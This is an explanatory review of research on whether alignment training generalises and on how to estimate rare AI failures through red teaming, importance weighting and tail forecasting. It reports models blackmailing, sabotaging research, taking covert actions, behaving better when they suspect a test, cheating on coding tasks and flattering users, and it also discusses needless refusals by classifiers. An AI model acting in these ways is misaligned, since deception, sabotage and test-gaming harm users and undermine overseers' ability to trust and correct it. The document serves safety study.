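Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop misconduct in agent dilemmas by training on such dilemmas, which would be the best way if a model needed examples of each kind of situation. They generated scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept for training the transcripts in which it behaved well. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

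| Additional training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in nearly the same situation as the test removed only a third of the misconduct. Adding reasons to the examples removed most of it. Chats in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, with no tools involved, worked as well as 28 times as much data about agents. The quality of the replies in these chats mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have,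 and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

Training on similar dilemmas also had a drawback that the tests did not reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs improved behaviour even in situations unlike the training material. In another experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not deal with blackmail.

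*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects across many more tests. The OpenAI researchers wrote conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared it with a model that received only the standard training. The model trained on the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests designed by other people, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. Its average score across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was also less deceptive when using tools, although none of the added data rewarded good conduct in tool use.

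In a stricter version, all of the added conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though it still cheated often. Its gain on one general test of misconduct was small enough to be due to chance.

These results contradict the idea that a norm holds only in the kinds of situations that the feedback covered. They don't show that feedback on ordinary conversations is enough, because neither team used ordinary conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write cases with conflicting interests, uncertain facts or misleading requests. In the advice chats from Anthropic's experiment, users could get what they wanted by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In terms of the trolley example, both datasets consist largely of cases where following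 the norm and completing the task require different actions. The test situations differed from the training situations in topic and format, but they involved the same kind of conflict.

The benefits also vary from norm to norm. *SIGMA* (2026) compared several ways to train a model on written rules. Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the rules before it acts, cut leaks of confidential information in a test from 73% to 3%, but blackmail only from 92% to 30%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained on a constitution that almost never answered harmful requests disguised as maths problems, but lied about facts nearly as often as before. Two of them also forwarded confidential documents on a prompt where the original model had declined. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour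 that follows from learning to cheat. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), frontier models working as agents still sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### Could the models tell they were being tested?

A model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI taught two models to reason about a short set of principles against deception and hidden actions. On 26 tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

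After the training, the models' written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if a model believed it was being tested and more common if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of testing explains part of the improvement.

Anthropic's experiments are partly protected from this problem. The models had finished their original training before the company published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have recognised it from their training data. They could still have detected that it was contrived. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, the artificial setting made misconduct more likely. An unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate both the original misconduct and the success of the remedy.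 OpenAI's gains on 53 tests are open to the same doubt, although it is harder to see why training on conversations about health would teach a model to recognise programming tests.

### Reward models and unfamiliar wording

Recent reward models do well on standard safety questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on questions with four replies each, only one of them correct. The 21 highest-ranked models picked the correct reply to 88% to 97% of safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Most did far worse at checking whether replies followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

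Small changes in wording can undo some of this accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase questions and replies. Paraphrasing should not change which reply is better, but a reward model with standard training lost 11.8 points of accuracy on safety questions, from 84.6%, and 5.0 points on ordinary chat questions. The researchers then trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores. It lost only 3.9 points on safety questions, but from a lower start of 78.9%. Across all the kinds of alteration they tried, it was slightly less accurate on safety than the standard model.

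Newer reward models seem more robust. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested models on a set of safety questions under ten small alterations. An older model lost up to 43 points, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B lost none under any alteration. Skywork also scored 96.7% on safety in *RewardBench 2*. But *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found paraphrases that reversed Skywork's preferences. The method identifies the words that most affect the score and has a language model replace them with near-synonyms, repeating until the preference flips. In one example, one reply suggested breathing exercises to someone who drank to feel better, and another approved of the drinking. A reward model preferred the first reply until both were reworded. Paraphrasing could also reverse the preferences of a reward model trained specifically for safety.

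These results are compatible because averaging over ten fixed alterations doesn't measure the same thing as searching for the worst wording. The search resembles the worst-case theorems, which allow a reward model to be accurate on average but badly wrong somewhere. A policy does something similar in training, so an unusual wording that scores too high is rare in the data but not in the policy's outputs. The hospital robot's emergency is different, because no paraphrase of an ordinary corridor would prepare a reward model for it.

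### From a failure rate in a test to one in use

Experiments that change the training data can establish that a gap in the data causes a gap in behaviour. For example, adding unused tools to the data improved the model's behaviour. But these experiments can't measure how often the resulting failures happen in use, because researchers choose the situations, as they do when they stage emergencies in a simulator.

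*AURA-Eval* (2026) tests agents on tasks that have a safe way to do what the user asked and on tasks that don't, where the agent has to decline or intervene. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of tasks with a safe option and 26.8% to 40.0% of tasks without one. All 20 models tested did worse when there was no safe option. A model's overall rate of unsafe actions therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. For example, a model with rates of 6% and 30% would act unsafely 18% of the time in a test with equal numbers of both kinds. If only one real task in a hundred lacked a safe option, its overall rate would be about 6.2%, and those tasks would account for only about 5% of its unsafe actions.

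Results on one test also poorly predict results on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests and found that the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was only 0.11.

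## Red teaming as a source of questions for human judges

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the test situations in advance. *Red teaming*, a deliberate search by people or models for inputs on which a system misbehaves, can also find failures that nobody expected, and developers can then ask human judges about them. To get enough comparisons about emergencies, the hospital robot's makers would need to collect about 440,000 comparisons at random, but only about 44 if a search reliably found emergencies.

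As a way of collecting training data, red teaming works in a loop:

1. Searchers look for situations in which the current system fails.
2. People judge how it behaved there.
3. Developers add the judgements to the training data and retrain the system.
4. The search starts again on the new version.

ReQueST also synthesises unusual queries, but does so while the reward model is still learning. Red teaming runs the trained system, so it can reveal failures that arise only through training.

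### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The better an agent is, the longer a random search for its failures takes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 random episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

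A network needs many examples of falls to learn which starting situations are dangerous, but the finished agent rarely falls. The researchers therefore trained the network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. For each past episode, the network received the starting situation x and a description θ of the agent at that time, such as how far its training had progressed. It learned to estimate f(x, θ), the probability of failure.

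To test the finished agent, the program draws a batch of ordinary starting situations, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. This saves time because scoring a situation takes much less time than running the agent. The researchers tested five humanoid agents and five agents that had to drive a simulated car without hitting walls. The table gives the median effort needed to find one failure.

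| | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, episodes | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving, time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes, plus 5 to train the predictor |
| Humanoid, episodes | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, time | 77 hours | 6 minutes, plus 70 to train the predictor |

A simpler search restarted the agent from situations in which it had failed during training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but for one of the five agents it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those situations and still failed in others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old situations could occur in the test, and none led to a crash. Developers who check a repair only on the failures that prompted it could likewise miss remaining failures.

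The predictor works only if old and new agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case where f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), so that g measures how dangerous a situation is and h measures how weak the agent is. An early agent that fails 1,000 times as often then provides examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. Errors in h don't change which situations look most dangerous. But training can create new kinds of failure. The Road Runner agent found its fatal corner only late in training, and a predictor trained on its earlier deaths would probably have missed it.

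### From chosen tests back to a failure rate

A search that favours dangerous situations finds failures far more often than ordinary use would. *Importance weighting* corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate after n tests is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, C_t$$

where X_t is the situation in test t, and C_t is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. A situation that the tests include 100 times too often therefore counts for a hundredth as much. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, however poor the predictor is, provided that the tests have some chance of including every situation in which the agent can fail.

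A good predictor makes the estimate less variable. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the true probability of failure. They use the predictor's estimate, f(x), in place of the true probability. To draw a test, their program picks an ordinary situation, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise picks again.

Suppose a predictor for the hospital robot puts the chance of failure at 25% in an emergency and one in 100 million elsewhere. The program keeps half of the emergencies and one in 10,000 of the ordinary situations, so emergencies rise from 0.01% of situations to a third of the tests. In 900 tests, the robot would face about 300 emergencies. If it blocks the team in 150 of them, the raw failure rate is 17%. Each emergency has a weight of about 0.0003, so the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.0003 / 900,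 or 0.005%, which is the true rate. By comparison, 900 random tests would have a 96% chance of finding no failures.

The estimate is unreliable if the predictor misses a danger. An ordinary situation has a weight of 1.5 in this example, so a single failure in an empty corridor would raise the estimate from 0.005% to about 0.17%. If such failures exist but the 900 tests include none, the estimate will be too low.

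Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than finding one failure. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, the researchers needed 15,000 weighted episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones. In driving, they needed 750 weighted episodes instead of 11,000 random ones. The weighted tests also helped them choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the researchers could not rank them. With the weighted tests, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

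In these experiments, a simulator detected every failure and could generate ordinary situations at will. With chatbots, people usually have to judge whether a reply is a failure. When people also write the test conversations, nobody knows p or q, so nobody can reweight the results this way.

### People as attackers and judges

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the loop at Anthropic. The researchers asked 324 crowdworkers to make AI assistants behave badly in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Each turn therefore gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and produced a comparison for the preference data.

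The workers made 38,961 attacks. Almost half targeted one model, and Anthropic used the comparisons from those attacks to train a reward model to score harmlessness. The company then used the reward model to train new assistants with RLHF, and to build others that generated 16 replies and offered the two with the best scores. Workers also attacked these assistants.

The evidence that this helped is mixed. Larger RLHF assistants were harder to provoke according to the reward model, whose scores RLHF had trained them to maximise, but the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. By those ratings, the assistants that chose from 16 replies were the hardest to attack, and Ganguli and colleagues suspect this was because they tended to be evasive.

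About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a fill-in-the-blank template, probably because Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where most of them worked, paid by the task. None of the attacks involved writing code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff also found a successful type of role-play attack that was missing from the workers' data.

The judgements were also unreliable. Red teaming can supply many more questions about rare situations, but it doesn't make people better at answering them. When three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement was 0.32 for five-point ratings and 0.49 for a simple yes or no, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some attacks asked for technical instructions that only an expert could evaluate, and the researchers didn't know whether the workers had that expertise.

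### Training against the failures that people found

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, repeated the loop several times to see whether it could make failures extremely rare. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. A language model continued short story excerpts, and a separate classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. The researchers chose this rule because people without special training could judge whether a continuation broke it.

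The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. In the first round of attacks, contractors tried to write injurious continuations that the classifier would accept. In the second, a language model paraphrased these continuations. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled the results of each round before the researchers retrained the classifier. The labelling was necessary because labellers judged only 46% of the first round's training examples to be injurious.

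The retrained classifier was harder to fool. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But when the researchers tested 100,033 random continuations, of which 2,447 were injurious, the original and retrained classifiers each missed only two, so the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

Daniel Ziegler gave a harsher verdict a few months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim of a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell. Using the tool, a colleague took only about 40 minutes to find a blatantly violent continuation that the classifier accepted. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Similarly, a robot trained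 on staged emergencies might learn to give way to actors in spotless uniforms.

The instructions were partly to blame. Contractors were supposed to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so most of them wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little practice on the worst ones. The researchers also retrained it only once while collecting the final set of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tactics. Ziegler recommended rewarding contractors for severe failures and retraining after every small batch. More data might not have been enough, however, because the classifier was a small network that failed to learn even the adversarial examples it had. With the cut-off set at 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set, most of which were injurious.

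### Automated search

Language models can now do much of the searching. Some behaviours are so rare, though, that an automated searcher gets almost no feedback. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in a million attempts, a searcher that samples 1,000 replies will probably see none and won't know that it is close. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce describe this problem in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Their solution is to have a second model propose replies that show the behaviour, then calculate how likely the tested model is to produce them. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, such a calculation can use the inequality

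$$\log P(\text{behaviour} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, p is the tested model, and q is the second model, which must produce only replies y that show the behaviour. Suppose q always proposes the same harmful reply. If rewording the prompt raises that reply's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the lower bound on the behaviour's probability rises a thousandfold. The search can therefore measure progress long before a failure appears.

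Transluce used a bound of this kind in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises. Transluce trained models to write realistic prompts that elicit a specified behaviour from several open models. The search found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries that lead a model to violate a written description of how it should behave. They note that optimising individual prompts tends to find strings that real users are unlikely to type. A category is also more useful to human judges than a single prompt, because developers can draw many different questions from it.

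### Do the repairs hold on new kinds of failure?

Both of these methods find failures, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also automates the repair. Its system starts with one example of a failure and generates hypotheses about which kinds of query cause it. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful queries and 20 similar but harmless ones, then uses the results to choose the next hypotheses. It sets aside some kinds of query for testing and trains the model on the rest. A language model judges the replies, so the loop needs little human labour.

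One of the failures was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. After the repair, a small model did this in 5.3% of conversations of the kinds the system had withheld from training. On a sycophancy test designed by other researchers, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that testing a repair on an automated searcher's own hypotheses, even those withheld from training, can make it look more complete than it is.

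Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents three to five existing tests for each of ten failures, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents devised ways to retrain small models, and their combined score was zero if any test failed to improve. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, nobody checked whether the fixes would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

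Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train an AI on dilemmas like those in Anthropic's blackmail test, because the AI then stops failing the test while most of the problem remains. They also tried using Anthropic's existing reward model to choose which replies to these dilemmas to train on. This worked even less well than a simple check that the AI had not misbehaved, and they think the reward model was itself a poor measure of good conduct in such situations. Questions about rare states are therefore of little use if the answers come from a reward model trained on common ones.

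### Needless refusals

Red teaming changes the mix of the training data. If the robot's makers add 2,000 comparisons from staged emergencies to their 20,000 random ones, emergencies make up about 9% of the data instead of 0.01%. This doesn't necessarily distort what the reward model learns about each state, because each comparison is between two behaviours in the same state. But if nearly every crowd in the data surrounds a patient in danger, the reward model may give a low score to approaching any crowd, and the robot may then refuse to cross a busy waiting room.

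Zhang and colleagues include harmless queries to prevent this kind of error. In their sycophancy data, for example, the user is sometimes right, and the model should admit its mistake. When tested on kinds of query set aside for that purpose, the repaired model wrongly defended itself in only 1.1% of such cases. The robot's makers could similarly stage crowds without a patient.

Redwood's classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, or roughly ten for every injurious one it caught. The original classifier rejected just as many, so the added attacks were not the cause. The researchers had chosen a very strict cut-off. This did little harm because the story generator could try again, and raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refuses a reasonable medical question can't replace the answer so easily.

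Concentrating on failures can also damage unrelated abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model on a fixed mix of 85% generated safety queries and 15% ordinary data, using settings chosen for the first model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. Their system avoided this by reversing the proportions, but the failure rate then fell by only about two percentage points.

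### Why a failure found is not a failure rate

Crowdworkers considered about 35% of their attacks on Anthropic's assistants successful. That figure depends on how hard they tried and doesn't measure how often ordinary users received harmful replies. Anthropic's researchers similarly point out that what a failure in an automated audit implies for real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

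Developers could partly get around this by using categories like those that Rahn and colleagues look for. They could measure the share of real queries that fall into each category and multiply it by the violation rate within that category. If a category covers one query in 100,000 and the model breaks a norm in 20% of those cases, it contributes two violations per million queries. The sum across categories would still leave out violations in any category that the search missed.

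## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test without failures still leaves room for some. If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n random tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np reaches about 3, so any failure rate above

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into an operation with no recorded complications. It works for n above 30.

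After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and even that rate could matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean more than 2,500 failures a day.

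The rule is especially unhelpful for conditional norms. For the hospital robot, 1,000 random steps have a 90% chance of including no emergency. The 0.3% limit is 30 times the share of steps that are emergencies, so a robot that blocks every team could easily pass. If the makers staged 1,000 realistic emergencies and the robot gave way in all of them, the limit would be 0.3% of emergencies, or about three failures in ten million steps of ordinary work.

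### Elicitation probabilities

Most tests record only whether a reply broke a norm. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful reply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gets more information from each prompt by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behaviour. For a chatbot, this probability is the violation rate in one state.

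Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few prompts often carry most of the risk. The researchers therefore try to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a large deployment, using a much smaller test:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the prompts that the model will receive in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
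4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction S of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. This gives the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Solving for that score and converting it back gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

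The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training, but they don't prove it.

Here is an invented example. A company tests 1,000 prompts that its chatbot should refuse, and the fitted line has a = −3.32 and b = −14.56. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves −log p for the worst one:

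| Number of prompts | −log p of the worst | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | −3.00 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 (the test) | 10 | −2.30 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | −1.61 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | −0.92 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | −0.22 | 29% |

If the company sampled one reply to each test prompt, it would have only about one chance in 20,000 of seeing a failure. With 100,000 prompts in use, the chance of at least one failure would be about 27%, and the ten worst prompts would account for more than three-quarters of the expected failures. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 300 failures in those 100,000 uses, while the line predicts about 0.3. This much tighter estimate depends entirely on the line continuing beyond the data, and it is sensitive to the slope. If the line had put the worst test prompt at six in a million instead of 45 in a million,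 with the same value for 100 prompts, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1% instead of 8%.

The concentration of failures in a few prompts doesn't by itself show that thin training data caused them. The method ranks prompts by how badly the model handles them, so the worst ones are few by construction. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability, because many small chances add up.

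### How close the forecasts came

The researchers checked the method on deployments small enough to simulate. They had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous information, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. This baseline extrapolates from typical prompts rather than the worst ones.

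Across all settings, the tail forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were more accurate, and 86% of those about misuse fell within a factor of ten.

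The tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Larger tests helped the tail method far more than the baseline, probably because the ten highest scores out of 1,000 lie further into the tail than the ten highest out of 100.

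These results mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any replies. A model can give away the same information in other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a telltale keyword. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but at least one later prompt did.

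Another experiment came closer to ordinary norms. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of background instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked a model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown for an update. They forecast how likely the model would be to make the wrong choice under the worst instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But when the probability of the wrong choice had stayed below 50% throughout the test, which is when a developer most needs a warning, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

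The forecasts could also help with red teaming. A developer with a fixed budget might generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### When the sample misses a whole kind of state

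*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight line. The tail must keep the same shape out to the scale of deployment, and the test must include the kinds of task that will score highest there. Both assumptions can fail on natural prompts. In one of the paper's comparisons, the highest deployment scores lay above the fitted line.

The second assumption is a serious problem for the hospital robot. If its makers measure the chance of a violation at 1,000 random steps, they will probably see no emergencies, so the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary corridors, perhaps from tight corners or crowded lifts. Extending that line may give a good forecast for the worst corner among 100,000 steps, but those steps will also include about ten emergencies, in which the robot blocks the team half the time. The forecast therefore fails even though the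 test and the deployment have the same mix of situations.

By the 3/n rule, the makers need about 30,000 random steps for a 95% chance of including at least one emergency. They need about 100,000 to expect the ten that the line requires. With a test that large, they could measure directly how often the robot blocks the team. Tail forecasts are therefore best suited to failures that become gradually more likely as situations become more extreme. They can miss violations of a norm that applies only when a separate, rare event occurs.

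### Estimating one small probability

Two other approaches estimate a small probability directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) fixes the output and varies the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) varies the output for a fixed input. The table compares both approaches with the tail forecast.

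| Approach | What it estimates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast | How bad the worst of n future prompts will be | The probability of a chosen reply, or many sampled replies to each prompt |
| Fixed output, random input | How often a random input makes the model produce a given output | The model's weights and an exact mathematical description of the inputs |
| Fixed input, random output | How likely one prompt is to get a harmful reply | The model's weights and an automated judge of harm |

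Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a particular word fragment would be a very small language model's top choice for what comes next. The models had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were strings of fragments drawn independently from a known list, such as fragments of Python code or English words. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs.

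Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target fragment, then use importance weighting to correct for the search. Two others work without finding such an input. The better of these splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real inputs into more than four billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

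All four methods beat ordinary random sampling, and the two search methods did best. On the four-layer model, the better search had an error score of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for the better of the other two methods and 2.62 for guessing a single constant. An estimate that was about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would score 1.48.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also point out that the searches often find no example of the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero. They developed an error measure that tolerates zeros, along with a new estimator that often did best when overestimates and underestimates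 counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method of recombining internal activity could score best because it tends to overestimate.

### Harmful replies to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues used realistic models and replies of normal length. They first showed that checking only one reply per request can miss many failures. They collected the most probable reply to each of 313 harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with safety training. Their automated judge rated that reply harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

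Some of this increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If each request gets 10,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests will have at least one false alarm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes, which matter more as the true probability gets smaller.

To reduce the number of replies needed, they alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by importance weighting. To keep the two versions similar, they can have the unsafe version write only the beginning of a reply and the original finish it. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary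 samples per prompt, so they couldn't directly confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues start many replies with the original model instead of the unsafe version. They pause at intervals, copy the replies that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome, and drop some of the others. The copies share the statistical weight of the replies they replace, so the estimate remains correct on average. They use the model's internal activity to choose which replies to copy, so this method also needs access to more than the text.

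An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a similar prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from five in a trillion to 0.15%. Ordinary sampling supported the general pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most dangerous rewordings. Because of this sensitivity to wording, which resembles that of reward models, developers have to test many wordings of each request.

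Angell and colleagues then asked whether estimates for some prompts could predict the worst case among others. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts with a probability of harm no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the formula predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was an easy test because the split was random, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The second group was also only a little over twice as large as the first, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated to deployments up to several hundred times the size of their tests.

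### More uses and different uses

A system can fail after release because people use it more than its developers tested it, or because they use it differently. All three approaches address the first problem. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that prompts have the same distribution in the test and in use. Wu and Hilton's estimates hold for the input distribution they specify, and Angell and colleagues' estimates hold for the prompts they test or others drawn from the same source.

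The assumption matters even when an estimate is very precise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of only about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, but the failure rate could be very different on another set of inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues observed such differences in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method needs only a model's replies, so they could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They drew prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that other model. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

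In a department with 100 times as many emergencies, the hospital robot's failure rate would rise from 0.005% to 0.5%. Its makers can correct for this if they know the new share of emergencies and if the robot behaves the same way in each one as before, but they can't account for a kind of emergency that is missing from both their tests and their records.

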